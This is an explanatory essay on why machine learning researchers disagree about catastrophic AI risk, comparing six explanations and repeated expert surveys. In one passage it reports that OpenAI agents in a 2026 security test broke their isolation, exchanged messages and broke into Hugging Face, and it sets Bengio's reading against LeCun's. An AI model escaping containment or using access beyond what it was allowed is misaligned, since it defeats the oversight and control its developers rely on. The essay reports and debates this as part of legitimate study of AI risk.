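# Why machine learning researchers disagree about catastrophic risk from AI: the competing explanations and the evidence for each

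## The split among researchers and six explanations for it

Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the machine learning programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text and can now write software and carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Some machine learning researchers think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and others think this is close to impossible.

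In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers' estimates of it range from zero to near certainty, and a large share of the field falls between those extremes.

### Who believes what

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, now warn of human extinction. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to calculate such a number, though he thought 1% would be a stupid answer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*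 (2026). In another interview he put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10–20% and called the figure a gut feeling, as NDTV Profit reported in *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Hinton denies that he is predicting doom. He gives numbers only to convey that the risk is serious, and said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

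Bengio has compared the industry's present course to Russian roulette with humanity (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, is more pessimistic still. He declines to put a percentage on the risk, but his book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

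LeCun, at the other end, told a *Fortune* reporter that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told an interviewer that he regards "superintelligence", the usual word for AI that is smarter than people, as a science-fiction term (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026).

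Hinton's estimate of 10% is a million times Ng's one in 10 million, even though Ng's covers a period ten times as long. Many researchers answer 5% or 10%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Aaron Scher of MIRI put the median nearer 10% in an interview with TVW, a broadcaster in Washington State. The survey worded the question in more than one way, which probably explains the difference between the two medians.

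These figures are hard to compare. Hinton's 10% is for the death of everyone within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment as well as death. A researcher could consistently answer 2% to the first and 20% to the second. It is also unclear how many respondents have a settled probability in mind. Some will write "5" because there is a space for a number, and may never otherwise have thought of extinction as a real possibility.

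### Estimates of risk and views on policy

People who agree on the risk can still disagree about what to do. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and said that it and his earlier employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, a figure Tom's Hardware used in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. According to NDTV Profit, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. The two men probably disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside such a company or outside it, which they could not resolve by agreeing on an estimate of the risk.

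People who disagree about the risk can also want the same precautions. LeCun, who expects no catastrophe, thinks that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini points out that an OpenAI safety researcher who fears that AI may do "great harm to the world" has made the same complaint. Both would presumably want better containment. Signing a statement or quitting a job is therefore weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

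### Six explanations

People have proposed six explanations for the split, and they are compatible with one another. Most proponents offer their explanation in passing while arguing about something else, and so often leave part of the mechanism unexplained.

#### The manner of outreach

Outreach means deliberate efforts to persuade researchers that AI risk is serious, through letters, essays, talks and recruitment. A well-known example from 2023 is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call for the world to rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit said it wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns.

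This explanation holds that the wrong kind of outreach pushed some researchers toward the opposite view. Most of the material for it comes from LeCun. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical and philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and attention into AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic" and the public warnings of AI executives destructive. A researcher might first hear that her work may kill everyone from people she distrusts, or in a tone she takes as an accusation, and so discount both the argument and the people making it. Her colleagues would then adopt the view they see among people like them.

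LeCun does not say that this is why he thinks the risk is negligible, and he gives technical reasons at length. So the explanation goes beyond what the researcher who best supports it has said. If it is right, researchers who read a technical argument from an organisation they dislike should end up much less worried than researchers who read the same argument from a neutral source, and some should end up less worried than they were before reading it. None of the other five explanations gives a reason to expect an argument to backfire.

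#### Commercial incentives

Each side attributes the other's views to financial interest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. Hinton responded in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down because he wants to sell more chips. Ng, by contrast, told the Senate forum that large companies hype fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants. In September 2026 he saw a new "wave of PR" with similar purposes, as reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. A few weeks later, in *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, a newsletter he introduces, he called fear-mongering an old tactic for winning publicity and influencing investors and politicians. Jordan criticizes the frontier labs, the companies that train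 the most capable AI models, over their plans to list on the stock market. He suggests in Cerf that a listed company could excuse a missed quarterly target by telling shareholders it was busy saving humanity.

Financial incentives explain the split in estimates only if they alter what researchers believe, or at least what they will write on an anonymous form. In Ng's account, money changes what companies say. Coxon contradicts him directly, saying that executives tone down in public the fear they express in private, as IBTimes Australia reports. Hinton believes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks and prefer the money, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, a Romanian report of his *Guardian* interview. In that account, money changes their conduct but not their beliefs.

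If incentives shape estimates of risk, a person's estimate should move after a change of job or the sale of a stake, even without new evidence. The order of events is crucial. Hinton's worry came before his change of employer, since he left Google in 2023 in order to speak freely. Comparisons between company staff and professors contain many selection effects, which are patterns that arise because of who chose to join or leave a group, or to answer a survey, and not because the group changed them. The incentive argument can also apply to people its proponents may not have had in mind. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a company that pursues an alternative to the models he dismisses.

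#### Loyalty to open source

Many machine learning researchers think their field works partly because people publish code and models freely. Developers publish a model by releasing its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. This practice is called open weights, or more loosely open source. Developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, so anyone who believes a model could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to oppose its release.

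On this explanation, researchers committed to openness are harder to convince that the warnings are true because they see that the warnings lead to restrictions on it. LeCun is again the usual example. A French article on the developers' site Developpez.com, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, contrasts his open-source approach with the strict regulation favoured by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. TVW also quotes LeCun naming "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. But that remark would fit just as well if he had first judged the takeover risk to be tiny on technical grounds and then, reasonably, worried more about monopoly.

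Changing the proposed remedy would help distinguish the two readings. If loyalty to openness lowers open-source developers' estimates of the risk, those estimates should rise once someone assures the developers that the proposed safeguards would not restrict open release. The rise should also appear among volunteers with no money at stake, which the incentive explanation would not predict.

#### Disciplinary training

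Jordan is the clearest proponent of this explanation. In Cerf, he says that many of the young people who talk about extinction at AI companies "aren't really engineers" but come from philosophy, the humanities or elsewhere, and have never built a product under discipline for real customers. He contrasts them with chemical engineers, who he says would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad things could get. Differences in training could plausibly divide people. An engineer learns to trust tests and failure records, and to treat a hazard as a fault in the design. Someone with a background in philosophy is more used to following an abstract argument about a system that nobody has built yet, and so may find an argument about superintelligence strong when an engineer sees no evidence in it.

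The best-known cases fit the training explanation badly. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won their prize for the same line of work but disagree sharply about the risk. Coxon, whom Jordan had in mind when he spoke, spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, according to IBTimes Australia. But individual counterexamples do not refute a claim about averages. If training matters, the gap between fields should already exist among students who have not yet taken a job or heard from a campaigner, and it should persist after they start work and change employers.

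#### Timelines

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. Hinton used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years or less, according to 凤凰网. Bengio, quoted in IBTimes Australia, said that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now be a few years away. LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

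A little arithmetic is enough to see how this could produce a split. Suppose for simplicity that only human-level AI could cause a catastrophe. Then:

P(catastrophe within ten years) = P(human-level AI within ten years) × P(catastrophe within ten years, given that such AI arrives in them)

Two researchers could agree that human-level AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and still differ on the overall risk. If one thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within the decade and the other thinks 5%, their estimates of catastrophe are 10% and 1%.

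We can check this by asking both to suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2035 and then estimate the risk. If timelines explain the split, most of the gap should close. It probably would not close completely for LeCun. He argued in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many areas at once, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and take over, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His argument is also an objection to the last term.

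Disagreement about timelines is also disagreement on the merits, since timelines rest on technical judgments about what current methods can achieve. This section lists them separately because a researcher can measure them directly and hold them fixed.

#### Disagreement on the merits

The last explanation is that researchers have considered the arguments and come to different conclusions. Jordan's disagreement with Hinton is an example. According to Jordan in Cerf, Hinton believes that scientists understand how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and pool what all the copies learn, and the system would improve roughly exponentially until it reached superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. This is an opponent's summary, and Hinton might put it differently. Hinton also makes a simpler argument that does not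 depend on these steps. He argues that people have never made anything smarter than themselves, and that there is no second try if an AI takes over.

The two sides also interpret the same events differently. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on a computer without step-by-step direction) were taking a security test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Batch. Bengio thinks the summer's events show that developers are now building AIs that have "their own goals", go against their makers' intentions and can escape containment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked.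 He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

The disagreement may have a crux, a question whose answer would bring the two sides closer together. Would agents of this kind still break out, or work against instructions, if competent engineers had built the sandbox and specified the task carefully? LeCun's position would be harder to defend if they would, and Bengio's reading would lose much of its support if they reliably would not. An adversarial collaboration is a study in which people who disagree work together to find such questions.

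If the split comes from the technical merits, people's answers to a handful of technical questions should account for their overall risk estimates, whoever they are. An open-source volunteer and an Anthropic employee who agree about sandboxes, gradual progress and the other cruxes should give roughly the same estimate. If the four social explanations are right, their estimates would still differ.

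### Three questions

People who argue about the split often treat three questions as one: why a particular person holds a view, why researchers differ from one another, and why the difference grew.

An explanation for why researchers hold their views may not explain why they disagree or why the disagreement has grown. Nearly everyone in machine learning gains something when AI succeeds, and that may well make any given researcher less inclined to expect disaster. But a motive that everyone shares cannot explain disagreement, which requires a cause that varies between people. A growing disagreement also requires a cause that changed over time. Researchers' degrees do not change, so disciplinary training could explain a persistent gap but not a widening one, unless people from other fields came in. Shortening timelines could explain a widening gap, because Hinton's moved a long way while LeCun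 still regards the leading technology as a dead end. Outreach could also explain it, because it came in waves.

The third question also assumes that the difference grew, which someone has to measure. Much of the available data comes from repeated cross-sections, which are surveys repeated on different samples. A wider spread in the later sample might mean that people's views diverged, or that different people answered. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, can distinguish the two.

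### Reaction and divergence in a simple case

Reactive polarization is a widening of the split caused by researchers reacting against the outreach or the people behind it. Independent divergence is the part of the split that would exist even if the outreach had never happened or had been done differently.

Two hypothetical researchers, Asha and Tomas, both put catastrophic risk at 5%. A campaign group then publishes an open letter, and around the same time a much stronger language model comes out. A year later Asha is at 15% and Tomas is at 1%. The letter may have polarized them, but the new model could also explain the change.

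Now suppose there had been no letter that year. The new model alone would have raised Asha's estimate to 12%, because she takes it as a sign that human-level AI is close. Tomas, who tried the model and found its mistakes more impressive than its successes, would have gone to 4%. The gap would have been 8 points, all of it independent divergence. The letter added 6 points to the gap. Three came from Asha, whom it persuaded, and three from Tomas, who disliked its tone and went down to 1% instead of 4%. Only Tomas's three points are reactive polarization.

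Persuasion and backlash both widen the gap here, although the campaign group wanted only persuasion. An observer who sees only the 14-point gap cannot separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the new model. The estimate of independent divergence also depends on the comparison. It is 8 points if the alternative is no letter. If the group had instead written in a tone that Tomas could accept, Asha would be at 15% and Tomas at 4%, which makes it 11 points. Anyone who gives a figure therefore has to say which comparison they are using.

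## Surveys repeated over time

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeated the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which makes it possible to check whether the split has grown. The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, so it has waves from before and after the letters and statements of 2023. No survey of its kind has run longer. Each wave is a new sample, though, so the survey is a repeated cross-section rather than a panel that follows the same researchers.

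### How the Expert Survey works

Grace's team invites people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. The team also paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders. About 15% answered, a somewhat lower share than in 2016.

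For the December 2024 wave, the team emailed 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, or about 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It published the results in September 2026. Researchers at frontier labs are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

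AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the survey's questions stay the same from wave to wave. In one of them, respondents give the chance of each of five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This was the only question on catastrophic risk in 2016.

Later waves added the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. By 2023 it had three versions, and the team assigned each respondent one at random, so any systematic difference between the answers to different versions comes from the wording. The first version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome. The second asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes it. The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the first.

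Respondents also predict when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. The term refers to machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls that "a very high bar" because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks.

### The four waves

The table gives the main results. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 median and mean come from Kauk, and the 2023 shares come from IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The 2024 figures and the years for machine intelligence come from Portfolio. A dash marks a missing figure.

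| Wave | Respondents | Median risk | Mean risk | Gave 10% or more | Gave 25% or more | Year when machine intelligence reaches a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% ("extremely bad") | – | – | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | – | 48% ("extremely bad") | – | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% (general version) | 16.2% (general version) | 38% ("extremely bad"); 41–51% (three extinction versions) | – | 2047 |
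| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (general version) | 18.3% (general version) | 51% (three versions pooled) | 26% (three versions pooled) | 2042 |

*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, gives the same median for 2024 and a mean of 18%. Zvi quotes the 2023 paper as giving 2060 for 2022, not 2059, but the difference does not matter here. The exact share of people who answered 0 is unclear, but in 2023 it must have been at least about 5%, because the middle 90% of answers started at 0.

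Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of machine intelligence moved 12 years closer, while the median on the "extremely bad" question stayed at 5%. That question has no deadline, so someone who now expects powerful AI in 2047 instead of 2059 can consistently keep the same answer. They might raise it if they also think that having less time to prepare makes a bad outcome more likely. If shorter timelines are widening the split among researchers, the effect should be clearest in questions with a near deadline, but the Expert Survey's only deadline is a century away.

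### Why the median doubled

Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can cause a large jump in the median.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, 20 answer 0%, 15 answer 1%, 17 answer 5% and 48 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%, because the 50th and 51st answers in order are both 5%. If three of those who said 5% say 10% the next year and nobody else changes their answer, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises by 0.15 percentage points.

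The real answers seem to have been close to this tipping point. In 2023 the share giving 10% or more was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, and in 2024 it was 51% for the three versions together. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, all numbers that people pick when they are guessing.

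The rise in the mean is less dramatic and less certain. The standard deviation of the 2023 answers was 23.0 points among 1,321 people, so the standard error of that mean was about 0.6 points. If about half of the 1,489 people who answered some version in 2024 received the general one, as in 2023, and their answers varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 1.05 points. The rise of 2.1 points is twice that, which is borderline evidence of any change, even if the same sort of people replied both times.

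Opinion can also change without changing the median. The median answer to the "extremely bad" question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share of people giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Of the changes in the series, this looks most like a backlash, since the 2022 wave came before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 wave came a few months after the Center for AI Safety's statement. But the team also went from two venues to six in 2023, and authors at the four new venues may have been less worried to begin with. Comparing only the NeurIPS and ICML authors in both waves would remove much of that problem. Kauk notes that the 2023 answers are public, so this would be easy to do.

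### Whether the split widened after 2023

The average estimate can rise without researchers disagreeing more. If every researcher added two points to their estimate, the average would rise by two points, but the differences between researchers would stay the same. The split widens only if the estimates of the worried and the unworried move further apart, for example because the worried raise theirs by more.

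The 2024 answers are far apart, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. It is unclear whether they are further apart than in 2023, because the spread is reported as a standard deviation and the range of the middle 90% for 2023, but as quartiles for 2024, and these can't be compared directly. Reporting the same measure for both years, plus the share answering 0 or 1%, would show whether the spread changed among the survey's respondents.

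Grace's team asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. This hints slightly at persuasion or alarm at new models, which would increase the share at the worried end, rather than reactive polarization, which would increase the share at the other end.

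Support for safety research has also grown since 2016, when 47% of respondents wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more than it did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey of machine learning researchers, put the figure at 68%. In the 2024 wave of the Expert Survey, 72% wanted more safety research. Most of the rise came before 2023. The 2021 paper defined safety broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, so someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd could easily support more safety research. Still, support would more likely have fallen than risen if years of outreach had turned the average researcher against the subject.

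### What the 2016 answers show

The 2016 wave comes closest to measuring researchers' views before the campaigns. Respondents already gave a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome and disagreed about the arguments.

In 2016, Grace and her coauthors asked how likely it was that the "intelligence explosion" argument was broadly correct. The argument holds that AI able to improve AI would set off a very rapid rise in capability. Of the respondents, 12% thought it quite likely to be correct (81–100%), 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely (0–20%). Half therefore leaned against the argument, and more than a quarter leaned towards it. Because researchers already disagreed in 2016, the open letters of 2023 cannot have caused the disagreement.

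This is good evidence against the strongest version of the outreach explanation, that campaigners created the split in 2023. It is weaker evidence that researchers diverged entirely independently of outreach, because outreach had begun before 2016. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had published an argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. The 2016 questionnaire included an excerpt from Russell's argument and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Some respondents may already have been reacting to these ideas or to the people promoting them.

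The answers about the intelligence explosion are also not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Someone can reject that argument and still expect a disaster by another route, or accept it and expect a very good outcome. The 2016 wave shows that researchers already disagreed about a major premise, but not whether their overall estimates differed more or less than they do today.

### Who answers, and who does not

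Most of the dispute over the Expert Survey concerns the 85–90% of invited people who do not reply. A reader called lilly made the basic objection in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader argued that many researchers are not very concerned about the risks from AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who did.

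AI Impacts replies that people who start the survey rarely stop. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was less worried than everyone who answered it, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

The reply also argues that there are too few worried respondents to drive the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, which is roughly an upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Among those who had given them little or very little thought, the median was again 5%. This is the reply's best argument, since people who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire because of it. It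 addresses the concern that enthusiasts were more likely to respond, but it is weaker against the possibility that people who find the subject irritating were less likely to.

There is little evidence on that possibility. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined the survey a link where they could say why, but only 12 used it. Two of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention going to "long-term" risks instead of "systemic problems". A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might not have responded for reasons related to their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts that the figure is so high.

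Suppose it is that high, so that nine of every 100 people invited in 2024 were refusers of this kind. Suppose also that all nine would have answered 0% and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The median for all 100 would then be the answer about 45% of the way up the respondents' answers. Because 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, that median would fall back below 10%. AI Impacts is therefore right that such refusals would not change the broad finding that the typical researcher sees some risk. But the share of the field answering 0% would be about nine points higher than the survey shows, which is a large increase at one end of the split.

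Survey non-response matters especially for reactive polarization. The researchers who have reacted most strongly against AI safety campaigners are the most likely to delete an emailed survey invitation from an organisation they associate with those campaigners. A backlash might then make the sample look more worried over time.

A change in who replies can also look like a change of opinion. Suppose 45% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more in one wave and 51% did so in the next. This could happen without anyone changing their mind if the response rate of worried people rose by 27% relative to everyone else's. The overall response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 waves, but nobody knows whether it fell more among the unworried.

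AI Impacts has checked some other sources of bias. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of MIRI and Oxford, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she says this was not a careful experiment. The team also compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents. Some groups with distinctive views replied less often, but this had little effect on the overall figures. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would predict only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people, so 15% is not low for a mailing of this size.

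Some critics suspect that the researchers who run the survey want answers that please their funders. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to introduce it. Her reply seems reasonable as far as deliberate distortion goes, but it does not rule out the milder worry that people in the AI safety community choose questions that interest their own community.

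### How the wording changes the answers

The wording of the questions strongly affects the answers. In 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. Such machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they could presumably do every job too, and a gap of 56 years is hard to defend. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large.

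The risk questions have a similar but smaller problem. The general version covers every way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, at any time. The other two versions each cover only part of that, so their answers should be equal or lower. Yet in 2023 the median answer to one of the narrower versions was 10%, compared with 5% for the general one. Respondents were randomly assigned to versions, so differences between the groups are an unlikely cause. Many respondents were probably making up a number on the spot, and a phrase like "human inability to control" or a concrete deadline probably made the scenario easier to picture.

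Another survey of machine learning researchers used a similar but not identical question and got a median of 2%. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts cites, found a larger effect. They showed one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than other respondents did.

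AI Impacts thinks that rounding to whole numbers does little damage to its result. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, so the 5% answers need another explanation. People who say they have thought a lot about the subject also give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of people who have not. Both points are fair defenses of the median, but they help less with the split among researchers, because AI Impacts concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. The survey therefore does not distinguish someone who thinks the chance is one in 200 from someone who agrees with Ng that it is one in 10 million.

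It is also unclear what outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other disasters. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". The question had also asked about permanent disempowerment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) had reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

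### The University College London survey

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their hopes and fears, to compare them with the public's. Asked an open question about their main concern with AI, only 3% named existential risk.

The team also criticizes the Expert Survey, arguing that Grace and her colleagues framed their questions as if AI researchers had privileged knowledge, which undermines the value of the answers.

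The 3% came from an open question, which records what comes to mind first, so it is compatible with the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over the indefinite future may name false information instead, because they think it nearly certain that AI is already spreading it. The Expert Survey found the same ordering when it asked about concerns directly. In 2024, 83% of its respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of powerful AI with badly set goals.

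Many researchers who put existential risk at 10% may hold that number loosely and rarely think about it, so their views may be closer to those of colleagues who answer 1% than they appear. Researchers who name existential risk unprompted differ from those who only assign it 10% when asked, and campaigners and critics can each cite the survey that suits them.

AI Impacts considers the University College London survey's methods worse than its own. Only 4% of the people invited replied, which is a real weakness. The University College London team also left out about 20% of completed surveys, chose whom to invite in a way that AI Impacts calls opaque, and does not appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias. The complaint about exclusions is less convincing now that the Expert Survey team has discarded 23% of the replies to its own December 2024 wave, although it had a clear reason.

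### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). These surveys are better suited to studying the split among researchers because the institute returns to the same panel of people each time.

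The institute asks for checkable predictions and scores them over time. So far, the public has expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, and the median expert has expected far less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies. For example, Portfolio reports that the median expert thinks generative AI will assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thinks 10%.

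In late spring 2026 the institute asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg column on Insider.gr. The question went out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Coxon resigned in September, so if the institute asks the same people again, it can compare each person's answers from before and after those events. The Expert Survey doesn't allow this comparison because its latest wave dates from 2024.

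Panelists also explain their reasons, which can show whether a disagreement is about the merits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters disagreed about how soon governments would restrict dangerous models, and both sides cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected restrictions soon took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected them later thought that voluntary restraint by companies made government action less necessary.

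The panel has no data from 2023 because it began two years later. Its members are not all machine learning researchers, and people who agree to make forecasts every month are probably more comfortable with probabilities than most of their colleagues. Some members will also drop out, and if those who find the questions alarmist leave first, the results will be skewed, much as non-response can skew a survey.

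### The polls of autumn 2026

The events of summer 2026 quickly prompted new polling. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Sandle takes this to suggest that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

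A single poll can't show that unease is "no longer" confined to campaigners, because that requires an earlier measurement. The closest comparison is the Expert Survey, in which 34% of respondents preferred a slower pace in December 2024. But they were asked what global pace over five years would make them optimistic, and stopping was not an option. The two samples also differ. A rise from 34% to more than half could reflect the summer's events, the new wording, or a greater readiness among worried researchers to answer a poll at that time. It is also doubtful that unease was ever confined to campaigners, since 48% of Expert Survey respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

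Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 and released 12 when SMARTmania reported on them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he finds absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented and that the people who agreed to be interviewed were mostly those with something to say.

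## Comparisons between groups of researchers

Michael I. Jordan explains the split by saying that people who worry about extinction tend not to have trained as engineers. A natural test would compare the risk estimates of researchers with different training. The closest surveys group people by job, region of study or what they have read, not by the subject of their degree. Job and reading are awkward substitutes because people may choose them based on what they already think about AI risk.

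### Field's survey of 111 experts

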